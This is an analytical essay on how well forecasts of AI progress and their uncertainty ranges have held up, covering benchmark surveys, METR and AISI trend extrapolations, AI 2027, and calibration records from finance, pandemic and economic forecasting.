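| Area | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
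|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes: not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make a first-rate text game: not done |
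| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: disputed |

If Cotra's probabilities are right, AI should end the year able to do the easier task but not the harder one in about three of the five areas. By August, it had reached that point in games and game design, had matched or passed the harder task in mathematics, and had not clearly reached the easier task in the other two areas. This is compatible with good calibration, but Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that tasks chosen for being easy to specify may be easier for AI.

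### Have forecasters learned?

Forecasters' ranges may have covered the 2025 benchmark results well because they had learned from earlier mistakes, as some certainly tried to do. In the 2022 tournament, a participant cited Hypermind's miss on MATH as a warning not to underestimate future progress, and Steinhardt corrected his own forecasts within a year. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks and too high on a third.

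Other groups did not improve. Hypermind's forecasters were wrong about MMLU twice in a row, the researchers surveyed in 2022 did worse than those surveyed in 2016, and LEAP's experts underestimated results on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025. Any learning seems to be concentrated among people who follow AI closely and check recent results, and it has mostly affected the centres of their ranges.

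It is also possible that the AI Digest respondents' views happened to suit 2025, since they expected fast progress and benchmark scores rose quickly. But short timelines were not necessary for doing well. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, though Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance. Three people from the AI Futures Project, whose staff hold some of the shortest timelines, placed between 10th and 41st, and they did worst on questions where they had expected too much progress. However, the respondents with longer timelines had also found the survey through AI Digest and its circle, so the comparison cannot show how AI researchers or forecasters in general would have done.

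Cotra's record is the best hint of how forecasts might fare in a second year. She overestimated progress on most benchmarks in 2025 and underestimated it on several capabilities in 2026, so lowering her 2026 forecasts to correct for her 2025 errors would have made them worse. Her errors seem to come more from year-to-year variation in the pace of progress than from a consistent bias, and forecasters have to allow for that variation with ranges that are wide enough.

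On balance, the evidence suggests that forecasters have learned a little about predicting benchmarks, but it doesn't show that ranges as wide as those for 2025 would also work in a year of faster or slower progress. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, closing it on 25 January. The most useful comparison will be among people who gave intervals in both years, because the forecasters will be the same while the pace of progress changes.

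## How ranges computed from past trends have fared

Forecasters can also compute a range by fitting a line to past results and extending it. Simple extrapolation has a decent record for medians. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as individual participants. The width of a computed range is more doubtful, because the standard formula assumes that the trend will continue.

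### How a fitted line gives a range

For time horizons, forecasters fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂ h = a + b × t + error,

where h is the time horizon of a record-setting model, t is its release date in years and b is the number of doublings per year. The points don't lie exactly on the line, and s, their standard deviation around it, measures the scatter in doublings. For a model released at a later date t₀, the variance of the forecast error is

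s² × [1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²],

where n is the number of past models, tᵢ are their release dates and t̄ is the average date. The 1 stands for scatter, since a new model would miss the line even if we knew the line exactly. The 1/n allows for error in the line's height, and the last term for error in its slope, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. To get an 80% interval, one multiplies the square root of this variance by a value from Student's t distribution, which is 1.44 for eight models and approaches 1.28 for large samples.

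In an invented example, eight record-setting models arrive three months apart. A line fitted to their results rises by three doublings a year and reaches 5 hours at the last model, with a scatter of 0.4 doublings around the line.

| Time after the last model | Centre | 80% interval | Variance from scatter | From the line's height | From its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.4 hours | 5.1 to 14 hours | 62% | 8% | 30% |
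| 1 year | 40 hours | 21 to 75 hours | 41% | 5% | 54% |
| 2 years | 320 hours | 140 to 730 hours | 23% | 3% | 74% |

The formula has no term for a change in the trend itself. Suppose the growth rate after the last model differs from the fitted rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of one doubling per year. The one-year interval would then widen from 21–75 hours to roughly 14–118 hours.

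The formula also treats the models' errors as independent. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that frontier models' time horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range where METR's data had only 14 tasks. If those tasks suit AI systems, all the estimates from that year are too high, which makes the slope too steep without showing up in the scatter around the trend line.

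### Which years to fit

A forecaster who fits a line has to decide where the data should start. The table shows three doubling times METR has published for the 50% time horizon. The first comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and the other two from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last column uses each doubling time to project the horizon one year ahead from 320 minutes, METR's January 2026 value for Claude Opus 4.5.

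| Years fitted | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

These figures illustrate the effect of the choice of window and are not a current forecast, because they predate METR's March 2026 correction to the underlying values. The correction lowered the values less for earlier models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), so it slightly lengthens the doubling times. If the reduction had grown steadily from zero at the start of 2024 to its maximum of 20% at the end of 2025, the 89-day doubling time would have become about 93 days, a far smaller change than the choice of window makes.

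A statistical interval for the slope doesn't capture this choice of window. On its older task suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period (interval 162 to 223 days). Starting from a time horizon of 320 minutes, that interval gives a horizon of 17 to 25 hours one year later. The doubling-time interval excludes the estimates from both shorter windows because it measures how precisely the data determine the slope of a single line, assuming that one line fits the whole period.

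There was little warning of the change in early 2025. An earlier version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the growth rates for 2023–2025 and for the whole period agreed to within 11%. By January 2026, METR's rate since 2023 was 50% faster than its rate for the whole period. Part of that gap came from the new task suite, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days but left the whole-period estimate almost unchanged.

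Progress after the paper came out is a fair test of its trend. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the paper's main authors, reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the following nine months. The trend's seven-month doubling time implies 2.4-fold growth over that period, and even a doubling time of 162 days, the fast end of the slope interval, implies only 3.2-fold growth.

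A range based on the recent data would have done better. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, notes that the original report also mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, which implies growth of 3.5-fold to 8-fold in nine months. But that estimate rested on six data points, and six models that do well by chance can look just like a faster trend. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending.

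Forecasters can handle the choice of window by using judgement to set a range for the doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) weighed several windows in *Timelines Forecast* and settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. That interval contains all three of METR's later doubling times. Starting from a time horizon of 320 minutes, it would give a range of about 13 to 149 hours after one year, far wider than the slope interval from the whole-period fit implies.

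They also considered whether the doubling time would change. Before allowing for AI speeding up its own development, Lifland gave a 45% probability to the doubling time staying constant, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each taking 10% more. The next table shows what these assumptions imply if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Each successive doubling takes | Doublings after one year | Doublings after three years |
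|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 2.5 | 6 |
| The same time | 2.7 | 8 |
| 10% less time | 2.9 | 15 |

The shape of the curve makes little difference to a forecast one year ahead, but it changes a three-year forecast by nine doublings, or a factor of about 500.

### Extrapolations checked against later results

A backtest applies a forecasting method to data up to a past date and compares the forecast with what followed. Ho and colleagues backtested the trend in their combined capability scores, extending it from the start of September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They deliberately chose a difficult date for the method, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model.

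Their fit to the full data shows how averaging two different rates can produce a narrow interval. The slope is 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they allowed the line to bend once, it bent in April 2024, with a slope of 0.35 before and 0.69 after. Both rates lie outside the interval. The bend itself is uncertain, because the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

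Ho and colleagues also extended the trend to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end is 11.5 times the lower. Under their conversion formula, three years of uncertainty in the slope would alone produce a ratio of exp(3.69 × 3 × 0.22), or 11.4. The interval therefore seems not to account for another change of pace or for error in converting capability scores to time horizons.

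The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the same kind of scores on another scale, has risen much more steadily since its growth sped up in April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, puts growth at about 15 points a year and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Extending that rate gives 166 for early September 2026, and Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 that month. But the same page reports that growth was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so extending the older rate would have predicted only about half the rise.

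Forecasts for single benchmarks are harder. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it to all the earlier groups. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for record-setting models. Predicting a general measure of capability first, then using it to predict scores, reduced the error. It fell to 9.5 points with Elo ratings, which come from users' choices between pairs of answers, and to 8.2 with a measure based on the models' shared performance across benchmarks. The paper's forecasts use Elo ratings because those were easier to obtain.

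The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the end-2025 scores in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* and with the medians from the AI Digest survey. The survey closed shortly before the paper appeared. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the table uses their forecasts for the best publicly reported agents.

| Benchmark | Computed forecast | Survey median | Outcome |
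|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The computed forecasts were slightly better than the survey on the first two benchmarks and much worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low because it relied on results from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best performance out of the models. Testers' effort can matter more than a year of progress. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple software and 62% with the best public software.

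The score forecasts came without intervals, but the backtest error can be used to estimate them. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, the 80% intervals would be 75% to 99% for SWE-bench Verified and 54% to 78% for Cybench. The outcome fell inside the SWE-bench Verified interval but outside the Cybench one. A similar interval for RE-Bench, scaled to its assumed maximum of 1.67, would be about 0.53 to 0.93, which also misses the outcome. The backtest probably understates the forecasts' errors, because some of its test periods lasted only two months and the forecasts ran for most of a year.

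Pimpale and colleagues published ranges only for dates. They drew 10,000 random resamples of their data and refitted the model to each. This method, called bootstrapping, measures how much the fit depends on the particular AI models in the sample.

| Milestone | Central date | 95% interval | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Not reached |
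| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | Not reached |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | Reached |

All three results are compatible with the intervals, but only RE-Bench had produced an outcome by then. That outcome came about a year before the central date, inside an interval nearly eight years long, which is weak evidence that the width was right. The intervals extend much further towards late dates than early ones because the time needed to reach a score is the remaining distance divided by the rate of progress, and a rate close to zero gives a very distant date. This asymmetry doesn't mean that late results were more likely than early ones.

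### A trend revised and then exceeded

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI systems complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

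AISI had checked how much the February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold a year, so no one model was responsible for the trend. Because every refit used only models already tested, the check can't show whether the next models will follow the trend.

The size of the miss is hard to determine because only six of AISI's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit on the amount of text it could process. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models mark a new trend or an isolated jump. It describes its curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction, but anyone who had used its doubling time to set a forecast range would have needed to allow for much faster growth.

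### AI 2027 and its authors' own ranges

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes one path of AI progress in detail, with dated figures. AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 in the scenario. The project concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

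The individual predictions behind that average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on the method used. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power.

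The result for time horizons depends on which version of the scenario's trajectory is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory originally graphed, which contained an error.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for further calculations. The new estimate left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and some of the predictions about computing power, so the increase alone doesn't show that progress had sped up.

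Because the scenario was a single path, a grade of this kind cannot show whether its authors' probability ranges were well calibrated. Lifland and Jurkovic published separate ranges for when a superhuman coder would arrive. They use the term for an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
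|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three professional forecasters, combined | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The scenario's date was earlier than all three medians. Someone who held Lifland's range would have expected slower progress than the scenario described, so progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace does not count against that range.

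These ranges were wider than the ones the models produced directly. Lifland's time-horizon model gave a median of 2027 and an interval from 2025 to 2039, and he moved both later to account for factors the model omitted. A month after publication, he revised the model in response to feedback, and its unadjusted median moved to 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052. A bug discovered later had made a second model's median about nine months too early. The first computed interval did not include the uncertainty from omitted factors, later revisions or bugs.

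Forecasts also depend heavily on their inputs. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Together with other changes, this made their median dates for a similar milestone about a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The authors have since kept adjusting their model's output by hand, but not all in the same direction. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of setting the model's parameters had given similar dates. That agreement is limited evidence, because all three feed into the same model and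 the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views.

An older case shows how one badly wrong input can undo an elaborate model. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's timelines model from some years earlier. According to the retrospective, she was close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve by a factor of 3.7 at the first rate and 243 at the second.

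### The same data as a flattening curve

Some researchers doubt that an exponential curve is the right one to fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

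This comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons that Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They measured both errors on the same data they used for fitting, which gives an advantage to a curve with an extra parameter. They also fitted their curve to minimise errors in the time horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. On the plain scale, a 20% error on a three-hour horizon counts for far more than missing a one-minute horizon completely, so the last few models largely determine which curve has the smaller error.

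Later measurements are strong evidence against that curve. Such an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original suite, the frontier at that point was between 94 minutes (o3, April 2025) and 138 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025), so the ceiling must be roughly three to five hours. Even the low end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, exceeds that ceiling, and METR has since placed Claude Mythos Preview at or beyond its newer suite's limit.

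Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off. Both the projections and the exponential were probably too low by February 2026, since a seven-month doubling time from the last AI model in the data gives a time horizon of just under four hours for that month. METR's suite can't show whether growth levelled off after July, because the strongest AI models had already reached its limit. The Epoch index, which doesn't depend on one suite, showed no slowdown by September.

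The disagreement is about whether new methods will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves, each starting after the last, can keep growing rapidly until the final one flattens. An exponential trend may therefore be a series of breakthroughs, and extending it means assuming more of them. Past data can't settle whether more will come. A LessWrong post on this problem is titled *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and a commenter on it expects estimates of this kind to depend heavily on prior assumptions.

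### What computed ranges leave out

The errors that fitted ranges tend to omit are often larger than the ones they include. The table compares several errors by their effect on a forecast of time horizon one year ahead. The first row comes from the invented example and the others from published figures.

| Source of error | Example | Effect after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter and uncertain slope, which the formula includes | Eight invented models | 0.9 doublings either side |
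| Choice of years | METR: 207 or 89 days | 2.3 doublings |
| Change in the estimated pace | AISI: 8 months, then 4.7 | 1.1 doublings |
| Change of test suite | METR since 2023: 165 days, then 131 | 0.6 doublings |
| Shape of the curve | Doublings 10% longer or shorter each time | 0.5 doublings |
| Correction of past values | METR, March 2026 | up to 0.3 doublings |

These rows overlap, so adding them up would count some of the uncertainty twice. For example, the choice of years matters partly because the pace of progress can change. For benchmark scores, the list should also include the effort testers put into each AI model, and for long-range forecasts, mistakes in the forecasting model.

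Most of the computed forecasts that missed were too low. Several of these misses share a cause, the arrival of reasoning models, so they amount to far fewer independent outcomes than their number suggests. This makes them limited evidence for moving the centre of the next range up as well as widening it. A line fitted only to data since 2024 already includes the acceleration from reasoning models, so shifting its forecasts upwards would count that acceleration twice.

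## How well people's ranges hold up in other fields

AI forecasts have produced too few independent outcomes to show whether people's ranges are generally too narrow. Other fields have longer records, and most of them suggest that ranges are too narrow. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value about half the time. Those intervals would need to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. But the 80% intervals in the AI Digest survey contained about 80% of the benchmark results, so widening them by the same factor would have made them far too wide. Whether evidence from another field applies to AI forecasts depends on what people there were forecasting, how quickly they learned the outcome and how researchers asked for the range.

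### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of US companies, to forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. Each gave an expected return, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, compared 13,346 of these 80% intervals with the actual returns. The last two rows of the table split the surveys by the VIX, an index of expected volatility calculated from option prices.

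| Surveys | Outcome below the range | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 30.5% | 36.3% | 33.2% |
| Calm period, June 2003 to November 2006 | 5.3% | 59.1% | 35.5% |
| VIX below its median | 19.1% | 51.0% | 29.9% |
| VIX above its median | 40.8% | 23.0% | 36.2% |

The misses fell almost equally on both sides, so the main problem was that the ranges were too narrow. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of one-year returns since 1950 spans 42.2 points, 2.9 times as much. The coverage formula gives a similar width factor of 2.7. The executives' forecasts had no detectable relation to later returns, so there is no sign that they had better information to justify narrower ranges. They lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets looked risky, but not by nearly enough.

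The 13,346 forecasts were for only 40 outcomes, and the years they covered overlapped. After allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues estimated the standard error of the coverage at 7.8 points, so coverage was still more than five standard errors below 80%. Only 5% to 8% of the executives contacted responded, but the researchers found no sign that overprecise executives were more likely to reply.

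### Experts and the public on COVID-19

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the UK public for 75% ranges on four questions about the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were mainly statisticians, disease modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. The last three columns give the coverage of the ranges from the experts, the public, and members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

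| Question | Experts' median forecast | Outcome | Experts | Numerate public | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 27% | 20% |

Across the four questions, the experts' ranges contained the outcome 44% of the time and the public's 12%. Part of the shortfall was bias, since the median expert expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred. The four questions are also not fully independent tests. Recchia and colleagues took the outcomes for infections and both death rates from one research team's estimates, so an error in those estimates would affect three of the four rows. They also asked for a best guess before the range, which tends to keep the ends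 of the range close to that guess.

Knowing more about the subject clearly helped in this survey, but it doesn't always improve coverage. McKenzie and colleagues asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% intervals about both the technology industry and the university. People's intervals for the subject they knew were centred closer to the true values but were also narrower, so they contained the true value about as often as their intervals for the other subject. Someone who follows AI closely may therefore centre a range more accurately than an outsider and still miss just as often.

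Recchia and colleagues also describe a review by Lin and Bier of roughly 5,000 ranges given at 90% confidence, mostly by experienced professionals working on real problems in their own fields. In all 27 studies, fewer than 90% of the ranges contained the true value. The shortfall varied a great deal, however, and on some questions the ranges were too wide.

### Economists whose ranges were too wide

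The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks economists for their best estimates of growth and inflation in the current and following calendar years, and for the probabilities they assign to different values. *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012) compares the uncertainty in those probabilities with the economists' actual errors for the years 1983 to 2010. It makes the comparison at eight horizons, from two years before the end of the target year to one quarter before.

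In the last quarter of the year, the economists' stated uncertainty about inflation was roughly two and a half times as large as their errors warranted. Their 50% ranges, centred on their best estimates, contained the outcome 90% of the time. More than a year ahead, the ranges tended to be too narrow, especially for growth. Leaving out the financial crisis did not change the overall pattern.

Shrinking all the short-horizon ranges by the same factor would not have fixed them. By the coverage formula, the 50% inflation ranges needed multiplying by 0.4, while the 90% ranges, which contained 96% of outcomes, needed multiplying by 0.8. Most errors were very small, but a few were much larger than expected under a bell curve, so cutting every range by 60% would have left the tails too thin.

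Clements suggests that the economists overlooked how much of a year's result is already settled by its last quarter. Annual growth compares the average level of output in one year with the average in the year before, so growth early in the year counts for more than growth later on. If each quarter's growth were independent, the uncertainty would fall by 82% between the first-quarter survey and the last, but the economists' stated uncertainty fell much less.

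A forecaster who updates a range for a year-end benchmark score could make the same mistake, though the effect is weaker because the score is a level on one date, not an average over the year. If progress in each quarter were independent, then with one quarter to go, half the original standard deviation would remain.

Economists who stated less uncertainty were no more accurate than the others, so a narrow range isn't evidence of skill. How well ranges hold up also depends on the period. Clements notes that Giordani and Söderlind studied inflation forecasts from the same survey for 1969 to 2001, which included the unstable 1970s, and found the ranges too narrow about a year ahead.

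### How the question changes the range

Some overprecision comes from the way researchers ask for ranges. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a 2004 study in which Soll and Klayman asked for 80% intervals in two ways. People gave some answers as a single range, and for others they named the two ends separately: a value they were 90% sure was too low, and another they were 90% sure was too high. Both methods should produce the same interval, but people were more overprecise when they gave a single range. According to the 2020 paper, Soll and Klayman's explanation is that separate questions lead people to consider more evidence. A forum post that Mandelkern co-wrote cites a study in which coverage was 39% with a single range and 57% with separate ends.

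Other ways of asking for ranges do better still. A blog post, *How To Survey Confidence*, quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80% intervals contained the answer 68.1% of the time. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports that overprecision almost disappears when people are given an interval and judge the probability that it contains the answer. Haran's dissertation tested a related method, in which all possible values are divided into bins and people give a probability for each. Intervals calculated from those probabilities contained the answer significantly more often than intervals people gave directly.

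People's beliefs may therefore be less overprecise than the ranges they write down. But a better question doesn't remove the problem, since the finance chiefs gave the two ends of their ranges separately and still reached only 36% coverage. The AI Digest survey asked for an interval alongside a point forecast, which is not one of the better methods, and still got good coverage, so the form of the question probably doesn't explain its result.

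### Practice, feedback and pooling

Finance chiefs learned surprisingly little from forecast ranges that missed. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the Duke record and followed individual executives across 14,800 forecasts. The average forecast matched the average return of about 5%, but only 31.5% of returns fell inside the executives' ranges, and in surveys after mid-2011 the share was 24.0%.

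After a miss, executives widened their next range by almost 15%. At that rate, an average range would need about eight misses to become as wide as the historical spread of returns. But the adjustments shrank, from 3 percentage points after an executive's first miss to nothing by the ninth. The executives who started out most overprecise widened their ranges by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the least overprecise. Boutros and colleagues show that someone who began with a firm belief that the market was steady would learn in this way, because it takes many surprises to overturn a firm belief.

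*Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get such feedback outside special settings. Weather forecasters do get it, and Recchia and colleagues describe them as particularly well calibrated. Their other example is the Good Judgment Project, whose members forecast world events in a tournament run for US intelligence agencies. Training and teamwork helped its members become very well calibrated.

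Pooling experts' forecasts can also correct for individuals' overly narrow ranges. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports five surveys of US experts between March and May 2020. Each survey's pooled range for US deaths by the end of the year contained the eventual count of 336,802. But the ranges were very wide, with lower ends between 6,000 and 118,000 and upper ends between 517,000 and 1.7 million, and all five were for the same outcome.

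In the same series of surveys, the short-range forecasts were too low even when pooled. According to Recchia and colleagues, the experts' pooled 80% interval for reported US cases on 22 March 2020 was 7,061 to 24,180, and the count was 33,404. For 29 March the interval was 10,500 to 81,500 and the count was 139,061, which was higher than 15 of the 18 experts had thought plausible. Averaging distributions adds width only where the experts disagree, so it can't help much when nearly all of them are too low.

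An organiser can also weight members by how well their ranges perform on questions whose answers the organiser already knows, as in Roger Cooke's method for expert panels. For a panel on AI, the organiser could use recent benchmark results that members haven't yet seen, though these test knowledge of the present more than forecasting ability.

### Ranges from language models

Language models' forecast ranges are usually too narrow, as most people's are. The best model that Qin and Andriushchenko tested gave 90% ranges that contained the true value 79.1% of the time. The typical figure for people is about half, though the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. The models could search news from January to August 2025 and had to forecast figures that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026.

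The wording of the request affected models as it affects people. When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the models gave wider intervals when the researchers raised the requested level from 80% to 90% and then 95%, but their coverage fell further short of the requested level each time. More reasoning before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but made little difference for GPT-5.1.

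Some of the questions may have been easier than real forecasts. Two of the three examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print ask for figures that were already public by August 2025: the death toll of an Air India crash that June, and the climate finance that rich countries had pledged in November 2024. A model can answer such questions by finding the right article, so its coverage on unknown outcomes could be lower. But newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and companies have released stronger models since the test. Anyone who uses a current model's ranges should check its coverage, preferably on questions about AI.

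### Which fields resemble AI forecasts

The table compares two kinds of AI forecast with the three main human records.

| Forecast | Time to the outcome | Feedback | How the quantity behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score in one year | 1 year | Outcomes every year, new results most months | Cannot pass 100% or fall below the best so far |
| Growth and inflation | 3 months to 2 years | Outcomes every year, new data every quarter | Usually moves by a few points |
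| Share returns | 1 year | Outcomes every year, prices every day | Swings widely, with occasional crashes |
| COVID-19 cases and deaths | Days to 9 months | Daily counts, but no recent pandemic to learn from | Can double repeatedly |
| AI capability in five years | 5 years | Very few outcomes in a career | Has doubled repeatedly |

Forecasting further ahead doesn't always make ranges worse. The finance chiefs also forecast the average annual return over ten years, and the historical spread was only 1.3 times as wide as their intervals, compared with 2.9 times for a single year. But good and bad years partly offset each other in an average, whereas errors in a growth rate accumulate in a forecast of a level. Someone who misjudges the growth of AI time horizons by one doubling a year will be wrong by five doublings after five years, a factor of 32. The economists' overprecision beyond one year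 is therefore a better guide to five-year AI forecasts than the finance chiefs' ten-year ranges.

The pandemic is the closest comparison for quantities that grow by doubling. Reported US cases doubled twice in the week between the two March dates. At the rates METR has published, AI time horizons take between 6 and 14 months to double twice. A forecast for a few days ahead in March 2020 therefore involved about as much growth as a forecast of AI time horizons for the next year. The experts' ranges were too low on both dates. The comparison is imperfect because governments and the public changed their behaviour in response to the epidemic, and a similar response may not happen with AI.

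All these fields have shocks that hit every forecaster at once. None of the 280 finance chiefs who answered in early 2008 gave a range that contained the following year's return. Coverage in one period can therefore be a poor guide to the next. The finance chiefs' coverage suggests that their errors, relative to their ranges, were about 2.4 times as large when the VIX was high as when it was low. If errors on the AI Digest benchmarks had been 2.4 times as large, coverage would have dropped from 81% to about 42%. AI progress need not vary by the same amount, but a sudden advance could plausibly have a similar effect.

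Having a stake in the result can make a forecaster's range narrower or wider. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Philip Tetlock in which experts who advised policymakers and appeared in the media more often were more overconfident. They also cite an analysis of over 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts, who were underconfident, perhaps because their superiors hold them to account. These studies tested probabilities of events rather than ranges for quantities, but they suggest that a public figure known for bold views on AI may give narrower ranges than an analyst who must defend every miss. Anonymous survey respondents have little at stake either way.

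A one-year benchmark forecast is most like the economists' forecasts, because new information arrives throughout the year, forecasters soon learn the outcome, and the quantity has limits. The economists' ranges were too wide for forecasts made late in the year and too narrow for those looking beyond it, so their record is no reason to widen every one-year benchmark range. People's 90% intervals typically contain the outcome 50% of the time, but that figure is a poor default here, and AI forecasters' own results should get more weight. Coverage may still vary a lot from year to year, because a new model can raise many scores at once, as a crash moves a whole market. One-year forecasts of time horizons or company revenue are more like the pandemic forecasts, because their errors multiply.

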